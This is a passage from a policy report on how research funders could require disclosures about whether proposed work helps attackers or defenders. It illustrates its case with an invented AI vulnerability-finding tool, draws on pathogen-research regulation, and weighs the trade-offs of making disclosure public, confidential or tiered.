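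The best form would probably ask applicants for both the effect they expect and the features it depends on. For example, an applicant might expect maintainers to benefit before attackers because the maintainers have signed an agreement to receive the results first. A reviewer can check the agreement and then judge whether the expected benefit follows from it.

Reviewers may also agree more easily on separate answers. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but less often about what would make it safer. Computer security offers another reason to avoid broad labels. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the net advantage of AI tools varies by tool and that research and deployment decisions can shape it. The questions should therefore cover decisions that applicants can still change.

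### An invented application

The application below and all its figures are invented. A university team asks for $800,000 over two years to build an AI tool that finds memory errors in open-source C programs and drafts patches. The tool also writes a short program that triggers each error, so maintainers can confirm it is real.

A weak disclosure might read: "This project is defensive. It will help developers to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them." This may well be true, but the team could write the same two sentences even if it planned to publish every triggering program the day the tool produced it, which would help criminals a great deal.

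A useful disclosure would answer more specific questions:

| Question | Useful answer | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks would the work prevent, and how? | Break-ins that use memory errors. The patches protect nobody until people install them. | The tool's results on flaws with known repairs |
| Who gains first? | The maintainers of 12 named projects, who receive all results before anyone else. | Signed letters from the maintainers |
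| What must defenders do? | Maintainers must review about five patches a week in total, and users must then install them. Two of the projects have no paid staff. | How quickly each project has made repairs in the past |
| What will the team release, and when? | Patches as soon as they are ready, and a paper giving overall success rates. The tool stays private until the average system has protection against 80% of the flaws it has found. | The publication plan, and surveys of which versions people are running |
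| What if the tool leaks? | Attackers could find the remaining flaws within days. The team would warn the maintainers but could not recall the tool. | The team's security plan |
| What would change the assessment? | A growing queue of unrepaired flaws, or the publication of an equally capable tool by someone else. | Counts of flaws found and repaired, and a search for similar tools |

The answer about when to release the tool depends on how many flaws have been repaired, not on a date. Suppose that after a year the tool has found 200 flaws, maintainers have published patches for 120 of them, and half of all systems have installed each patch. The average system is still open to the 80 unpatched flaws and to half of the other 120, or 140 in total. Six months later, maintainers have patched 180 of the 200 flaws, and 80% of systems have installed each patch. The average system is now open to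 20 + 36, or 56. Releasing the tool after one year would therefore give attackers more than twice as many openings as releasing it after 18 months. Even at 18 months, the average system is protected against only 72% of the flaws, so the team would have to wait longer.

The team should stop waiting if someone else publishes an equally good tool. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites work by Shapiro and Siegel, who studied when states should publish information that terrorists could use. They found that the effect of publishing on security depends on how likely attackers are to already have the knowledge and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. Once attackers have a similar tool, keeping this one private protects very little and prevents other defenders from using it.

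The answer about who gains first has to name particular defenders. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, which sets out ways for AI developers to give defenders better access than attackers, advises developers to consider each defender's role and maturity. An experienced maintainer can act on a list of flaws immediately, but a hospital with two technicians may only be able to use a finished patch.

These answers help a reviewer find the weakest part of the plan. If the tool is likely to find flaws faster than maintainers can review patches, the funder could ask the team to slow its search, or to spend some of the $800,000 on another patch reviewer, without first deciding whether the project favours offence or defence. The answers don't prove that the tool favours defence, since nobody knows how many of the same flaws attackers would have found anyway.

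### Asking again when more is known

An applicant has to complete the form when people know least about the work. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and waiting doesn't solve it, because by the time people can see a technology's effects, so much else depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

Sandberg thinks useful foresight is sometimes possible despite this. He expects it to be easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition. People could tell before anyone had built one that they would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

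The patching tool meets two of these conditions. Finding flaws is its defining feature, so its value to attackers is obvious, and the results of earlier tools give some idea of how well it will work. But because it is software, a leaked copy could spread within hours, leaving observers no time to learn from a few early cases.

The best response to the dilemma is for the funder to ask again at milestones, while it can still influence what happens. The patching team could update its answers when the tool produces its first results, after a year, and before releasing the tool. By then it could replace its guesses with actual counts of flaws and repairs. The funder could also hold back the last $160,000 until the final review, which would give the team a reason to cooperate, although it could still publish if it were willing to lose the money.

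Some decisions, such as whether to keep a method secret, can't wait for a milestone. A team that has discussed its method at conferences for a year can no longer keep it private. According to Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, IARPA weighed the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy before any programme started.

The funder also shouldn't wait for somebody to get hurt. Nielsen argues that society learns about safety quickly when harm falls immediately and visibly on customers, but much more slowly when it falls on third parties or is hard to trace. He writes that three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year, and other manufacturers rapidly learned to build safer aircraft. By contrast, a company that loses its customers' records may never discover which tool the thieves used to find the flaw. Milestone reviews should therefore check for early signs of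 trouble, such as the length of the repair queue.

Asking the same questions at every milestone can also repeat the same mistake. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, observes in *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* that uncertain risks have often come to light late because they did not fit accepted models of risk. Authorities banned three neonicotinoid insecticides only after scientists and civil society organisations showed that earlier assessment procedures were flawed. At least one reviewer at each milestone should therefore be new to the project and free to raise risks that the form leaves out.

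### When every applicant claims to be defensive

If a funder offers money for defensive work, applicants have a reason to describe their work as defensive. Suppose 30 of 100 applications are for work that favours defence. If all 30 applicants say so, and so do 35 of the other 70, the funder receives 65 claims, of which 46% are correct. If every applicant makes the claim, only 30% are correct, and the funder can't use it to tell the applications apart.

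Owocki and Schmachtenberger worry about projects that are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask", though they don't name any. Widder's *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) provides some evidence from a related setting. Widder examined the US Department of Defense's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. He argues that calls framed as basic research still recruited academics to a war-fighting agenda, and that the label sheltered researchers from difficult moral questions. This is one critic's reading of funding documents, and it doesn't show how often applicants mislabel their work. But it suggests that a reassuring label can suit both the funder and the researcher, so they shouldn't be the only judges of whether a project is defensive.

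Applicants find it harder to make false claims when the funder asks for features it can check. Anyone can call a tool defensive, but the patching team can't easily produce letters from 12 maintainers who haven't agreed to take part. The funder can also make the answers conditions of the grant, so a team that promised to keep its tool private would break the agreement by publishing it early.

Applicants can still choose which features to mention. The patching team might say that its code will stay private but not that its paper will be detailed enough for a competent criminal to rebuild the tool. To catch such omissions, the funder needs someone with no stake in the project. The Rathenau Instituut notes that funders can require a research programme to organise critical counter-research, as happened in NanoNext, a Dutch nanotechnology programme. For the patching tool, the funder could set aside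 5% of the grant, or $40,000, for another laboratory to try to rebuild the tool from the draft paper and use it for an attack.

The funder should also reward good answers, whether they suggest that a technology favours offence or defence. An applicant who identifies a serious offensive use and offers a workable safeguard should score higher than one who claims there is no such use. Otherwise the funder would mostly be penalising candour. It would help to tell applicants in advance what the funder will do with their answers. UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* sets out what the funders will do as well as what they expect from researchers, and an offence-defence form could do the same.

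Forecasts are harder to police than features, but a funder can keep score. The Institute for Progress recommends concentrating on short-term forecasts that resolve while the forecaster is still in post. The patching team might estimate the chance that maintainers will accept at least 100 of its patches in the first year. A common way to mark such an estimate is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

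The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the team privately believes the chance is 60%. If it says 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, which is the best it can expect. If it exaggerates and says 90%, its expected score worsens to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33.

But an $800,000 grant matters much more to the team than a good score. The method can therefore encourage honesty only if the funder considers the scores when the same people apply again, and it won't influence applicants who will never need another grant.

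### Who should judge the answers

Applicants know the technology best, but they want the money. Programme officers can compare many projects, but they may become attached to the ones they have chosen. The Institute for Progress warns that DARPA's programme managers could face pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion. It suggests a dedicated forecasting team or the agency's existing technical council as alternatives.

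A specialist panel is more independent, but having it read every disclosure would be too expensive. It would make sense for applicants to supply the answers, officers to check the evidence and pick out doubtful cases, and a panel to examine only those. Training the officers might be cheap. The Institute for Progress cites research in which one hour of training improved people's forecasts by about 14% over the following year, although those forecasters weren't judging grant applications.

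The panel needs people who understand how attackers and defenders work. For the patching tool, it might include a software maintainer, someone hired to test networks by breaking into them, and a hospital's IT manager. A panel of only AI researchers could judge whether the tool would find flaws, but might not know how long a hospital takes to install a patch. The panel would also have to handle the answers carefully, because a detailed account of possible attacks could help someone carry them out.

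Adding more judges helps only if they share what they know. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a misjudgment by any one of several well-meaning actors can harm everyone. If ten funders independently consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The same independence among funders helps beneficial projects, because only one funder has to recognise a project's value. Funders therefore have good reason to share warnings about dangerous projects, but less reason to agree on a common list of approved defensive ones, since a good project left off the list by mistake could be unable to find funding.

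### What a flag can justify

Even a good panel will make mistakes, and these matter most when what it is looking for is rare. The figures here are illustrative because nobody seems to have measured how accurately reviewers judge the offence-defence balance.

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which ten are offence-favouring. Its review catches 80% of those ten, which is eight. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99. The review therefore flags 107 proposals, of which only eight, or about 7.5%, are offence-favouring.

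The reviewers in this example judge nine out of ten harmless proposals correctly, but there are so many harmless proposals that the wrongly flagged tenth far outnumbers the eight real cases. For half the flags to be right, reviewers could wrongly flag only eight of the 990 harmless proposals, or about 0.8%. This seems very demanding when well-informed people disagree about brain-computer interfaces and missile shields.

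The funder could send flagged proposals to a second panel, and then a third. If each panel is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, and only proposals flagged by every panel so far stay on the list, the expected results are:

| Panels that have flagged the proposal | Proposals still flagged | Truly offence-favouring among them | Share of flags that are right | Offence-favouring proposals missed |
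|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 107 | 8 | 7.5% | 2 |
| Two | 16.3 | 6.4 | 39% | 3.6 |
| Three | 6.1 | 5.1 | 84% | 4.9 |

By the third panel, most of the flags are correct, but the funder has missed nearly half of the proposals it was looking for. Real panels would probably do worse, because they would read the same application and tend to make the same mistakes.

If the funder refused every proposal that the first panel flagged, it would turn down 99 harmless projects to stop eight harmful ones, or about 12 for each. That would be worthwhile only if funding a harmful project did more than about 12 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. A project that might make a plague more dangerous could easily do that much damage, but most software tools probably wouldn't. The patching tool might be one of the harmless projects refused.

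When a harmless project is flagged, requiring safeguards costs much less than refusing it. Suppose each flagged project has to spend 2% of its budget on a release plan and an outside test. If the projects are of similar size, safeguards for the 99 harmless ones cost about as much in total as refusing two of them. The safeguards would have to work, though, and some harmful projects would get round them.

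Given these error rates, a flag is enough reason for a funder to ask more questions and require inexpensive safeguards, but not to refuse a project. A funder should refuse only if a separate, detailed review finds a specific route to severe harm and no safeguard that would block it.

A larger share of the flags would be correct in a programme where offence-favouring work is common. If 100 of 1,000 proposals in a computer-security programme were offence-favouring, the same review would flag 170 proposals, and 80 of those flags (47%) would be correct. A funder with limited time for reviews should start with such a programme rather than a general one that includes the eels.

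A proposal without a flag isn't necessarily safe, because the first panel missed two of the ten. The funder can reduce the damage from these misses by applying the least burdensome safeguards to a whole type of work. For example, it could require all researchers who search for software flaws, whether or not their proposals were flagged, to report the flaws privately to the maintainers before publishing anything.

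## Could a disclosure requirement help attackers or drive research elsewhere?

In the invented application, the patching team names 12 software projects, says two have no paid staff, and admits that attackers with its tool could find the remaining flaws within days. A reviewer needs all of this to judge the plan, but a criminal could use it to choose a target. A frank account of how people could misuse research is therefore itself an information hazard.

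Even a result without technical details can be hazardous if it gives people the idea of trying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes its own finding as hazardous in this way, because it showed that a lack of training had become less of an obstacle. The paper was published anyway so that people working on biosecurity could prepare, but it gave only aggregated results and no instructions. A funder can't rely on aggregated results in this way, because it has to judge a particular project.

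### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, provides a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote it for research results, but it also applies to what applicants write on a disclosure form.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway. It helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. Suppose a paper raises a beginner's chance of carrying out an attack from 0 to 1%, a trained biologist's from 2% to 30%, and a state laboratory's from 85% to 90%. The biologist gains far more than the other two. Publishing code or a finished tool as well would extend the zone to less skilled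 people.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could make it.

How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on how many people would start work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be spread. With software flaws, all three favour defenders. A programmer who learns of a flaw can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs update themselves. But there is still no vaccine for HIV after decades of research, so publishing how to make a similar virus might help attackers without leading to a defence.

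Physical systems can be just as hard to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

The contrast between software and biology is less sharp in practice. Hospitals take more than a year on average to install a patch, so a published flaw can stay open there that long. Some defences, such as air filters, also work against unknown viruses. But people can install a filter without knowing how to make a virus, so publishing the instructions would still do little for defenders.

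AI does not fit clearly into either group. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students recreated the model to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that researchers often withhold a software flaw for only about a month. That is enough time to patch the flaw, but no comparable fix would make readers recognise fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so their conclusion isn't a general case for secrecy.

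The framework suggests that a funder should treat some answers on the form as more sensitive than others. Criminals can probably find out for themselves which software projects have no paid staff. But if a virologist explains which mutation would defeat a drug, a skilled attacker might learn something new, and a replacement drug could take years to develop.

### Public, confidential and tiered disclosure

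A funder can publish the answers, keep them confidential, or show different readers different amounts.

| Disclosure | Who reads the answers | Help to attackers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Greatest | Whether the answers were frank and the funder acted on them |
| Tiered | The public sees a summary, and vetted specialists see more | Depends on the summary and the vetting | That a review took place, and its broad conclusion |
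| Confidential | The funder and its reviewers | Least, if nobody leaks or steals the files | Almost nothing |

Some people who work on AI risk support tiered disclosure. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They also thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact numbers. For example, the patching team could publish its rule that the tool stays private until most systems are protected, without naming the projects that are slow to make repairs.

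*The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) sets out tiers of access for a registry of scammers' methods. Researchers and defenders who identify themselves can read descriptions of known scams, because attackers already know them. Only vetted organisations, such as banks and victim-support groups, can read what makes particular kinds of people vulnerable. A profile of a lonely person who trusts authority would help criminals choose targets as well as helping charities decide whom to warn.

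Each step towards secrecy makes it harder to hold the funder to account. Gans and Murray (2012), in *Funding Scientific Knowledge*, cite Senator Moynihan's warning that under secrecy "the public cannot know the extent or the content of regulation". If a funder ignored a clear warning on a confidential form and the project later caused an outbreak, the public might never learn of the warning.

Annual reports only partly solve this. The scam registry's operator would report each year on whom it had admitted and removed, and on any confirmed misuse. The U.S. Government policy on high-risk biology also requires the national review body to publish its recommendations each year, but without details that could compromise security or commercial secrets. A reader might learn that the body had opposed five of 30 projects, but not whether it had chosen the right five. An independent auditor with access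 to the full files could check this.

Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) favours tiered access to sensitive research, but accepts that restrictions concentrate power and that wide access may speed up work on countermeasures. Vetting could also easily exclude a skilled volunteer who has no university post while approving a careless professor.

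Confidential files can also leak. If each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of a leak is about 2% with 20 readers and 0.3% with three. A database of thousands of frank answers would be worth stealing. The safest approach is to collect less information. An applicant could write that a virus "might resist the standard treatment" and explain the mechanism only if a reviewer needs to know it.

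### When the funder also requires openness

Many funders require grantees to publish their work. According to the Congressional Research Service, American agencies must make grantees' publications and supporting data freely available without delay. Classification is the usual way to restrict research, but it would be excessive for a patching tool that needs to stay private only until people have installed the patches. Balvi's open-source condition would cause a similar problem by requiring the team to publish the tool.

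Existing exceptions to publication rules may not cover research that attackers could misuse. The National Science Foundation terms that Gans and Murray quote call for prompt publication. The terms allow exceptions to protect study participants, the validity of results or the "legitimate interests of investigators", but don't mention misuse.

But universities already accept delays for commercial reasons. The University of California, Berkeley's standard contract gave a company that funded research 30 days to review a paper, and up to 60 more if it wanted a patent. A funder could allow the same 90 days for safety. That would give most sectors, though not hospitals, enough time to install a software patch. No fixed delay would make it safe to publish instructions for a dangerous virus.

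### Which researchers would refuse the money

Researchers who dislike a funder's condition can look for money elsewhere. Gans and Murray model this choice, although they use "disclosure" to mean publishing results, not reporting risks.

In their model, each project has a scientific value, *b*, and an immediate commercial value, *v*. A scientist who publishes gains *b* in reputation. A company may offer more money but want the results kept secret. If the public funder requires publication and forbids the scientist to profit, the scientist prefers the grant to secret private funding when:

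*b* > the private profit left after costs

That profit rises with *v*. If *b* is 0.4, the scientist takes the grant when the profit is 0.3, but when it is 0.5 the scientist takes the company's money and the results stay secret. Some projects are so valuable that a company can let the scientist publish and still make money, and these are privately funded too. The condition therefore drives away the most commercially valuable projects.

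Subtracting the burden of disclosure, *c*, from the value of the grant, *b*, extends the model to an offence-defence disclosure. The scientist then accepts the grant if *b* − *c* is greater than the private profit. For a study of eels, *c* might be ten minutes of form-filling. For a project that needs months of review, *c* could be large enough to change the decision, so risky projects with commercial backers would be the first to turn down grants.

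If a disclosure requirement drives some projects to other funders, its effect on total harm depends partly on how dangerous those projects become after they leave. Suppose a funder supports 20 risky projects, each with one unit of expected harm. After it introduces the requirement, 14 stay and adopt safeguards that halve their expected harm, while six move to private funding. If the six are no more dangerous than before, total expected harm falls from 20 units to 13. But if they also escape other oversight and become three times as dangerous, the total rises to 25. In this example, the requirement increases total expected harm if moving more than roughly doubles a project's harm.

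Gans and Murray cite a 1996 survey in which 14.5% of life scientists with industry funding said their work had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without such funding. Companies may choose to fund work that is easier to keep secret, but the difference suggests that outsiders would see less of a project after it moved to industry funding.

Other evidence suggests that few projects would move. In 1980 the United States began letting universities patent federally funded inventions, which should have attracted more commercially valuable projects to public funding. Gans and Murray found little evidence that the change affected the number or mix of university projects. Their model also assumes that any profitable project can find private funding, but many virologists have no product to sell.

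### Delay, cost and harm to defensive work

The United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins in 2002, after the anthrax letters. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after the change:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
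| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Compared with the unregulated bacterium, the cost per paper rose 3.7 times as much for anthrax and 1.5 times as much for Ebola. The rules can't explain all of this, because funding also grew quickly and the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Scientists also kept working on these pathogens, and the total number of papers on them rose markedly.

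The American pause of 2025 gives more direct evidence of harm to defensive work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the pause stopped 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the 40 projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The article also quotes scientists' reactions to the policy that followed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could turn out to be too strict or too lax.

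In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson defends the policy. He asks its critics for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research that helped develop a test, drug or vaccine. But he considers work on natural viruses essential. When a hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew it did not spread easily between people.

If he is right, a narrow ban would do little harm to defenders, but it would be hard to keep narrow. In October 2026 the National Institutes of Health revived a network that studies emerging diseases, but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Wain-Hobson's argument against enhancing viruses does not apply to looking for natural ones.

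Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed funder or country because of these rules. A pause of more than a year gives researchers an obvious reason to move, especially those on short contracts. But a disclosure requirement alone would probably have smaller effects, because filling in a form is much less burdensome than complying with licensing rules, pauses or bans.

### How much research grant conditions can reach

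According to Gans and Murray, the United States spent $350 billion on research and development in 2008 (all figures in 2000 prices). Industry paid for over $200 billion of this, and the federal government for about $85 billion, or 24%. These figures are old and cover every field. There seems to be no current estimate of how much risky research in AI or biology depends on grants.

Grants probably pay for a very small share of the work on the most capable AI models, because companies fund most of it. A grant of the size the patching team wants would cover only a small fraction of the cost of training one. Grants matter more for small specialised models and open-source security tools, which university teams can afford to build.

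Public and charitable money matters more in biology than in AI, because much research on pathogens has no immediate commercial value. Suppose funders' conditions cover 60% of the risk from pathogen research but only 5% of the risk from advanced AI, and the safeguards they require remove 30% of the risk covered. Total risk would then fall by 18% in biology and 1.5% in AI.

A funder can influence research it doesn't pay for by attaching conditions to institutions as well as projects. According to Mondaq, American institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must now assess all their life-sciences research, whoever pays for it. Institutions without federal money may become ineligible for future grants and contracts if they ignore equivalent safeguards, but this won't affect a company that never intends to apply for them.

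### Ways to limit avoidance

**A common standard** would stop applicants from looking for the least demanding funder. Three British funders have shared a policy since 2005, and American agencies now have one definition of dangerous research and one national review body, but each agency will still write its own guidance. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how several agencies added stricter rules of their own after the 2002 law. There is no international standard, and the United States only encourages other countries to stop such research.

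A common standard also doesn't make private money less attractive, and any mistake in the standard affects every funder that uses it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about the American policy's vague wording.

Exempting low-risk fields would reduce the burden the most. If 1,000 applicants each spend five hours on a form, the total is 5,000 hours. If 900 of them answer a ten-minute screening question instead, the total falls to 650 hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes something similar for AI safety research, with light requirements for exploratory work and full requirements for claims that will inform deployment decisions.

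The United States earlier tried a narrow scope in biology, using a list of 15 agents and toxins. A screening question about what the work could do would be less likely than a list to miss newly engineered viruses.

Help with the paperwork would matter most to small institutions. The American policy requires five experts whether an institution has two potentially dangerous projects or 50, and a small college may struggle to assemble them. Funders could pay for a group of experts that several colleges share.

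Applicants may also need protection from punishment for being frank. Participants in the workshop on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested safe harbours, which would limit the liability of people who report risks. A funder could promise not to penalise honest forecasts that turn out wrong, while still punishing applicants who hide facts. No research funder seems to have tested this.

Funders could also pay more to researchers who accept restrictions. Gans and Murray suggest covering all of a project's costs if the researchers give up commercial rights, and only part if they keep them. A funder could similarly pay the patching team in full if it accepts a controlled release, and only in part if it wants to decide alone when to release the tool. Every applicant would still complete the form, and some projects would be too dangerous to fund on any terms.

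**Parallel duties on companies** are the only measure here that would cover research with no connection to public money. According to the American policy on biology, stopping privately funded work would need further legislation, which officials are still exploring. For AI, the European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whoever pays for the work.

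*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests controlling access to computing power, because autonomous AI scientists need a lot of it. Such controls could cover companies that never apply for a grant, but would probably miss small biology models, which need far less. University teams often build such models with grant money, so a funder's conditions could still cover them.
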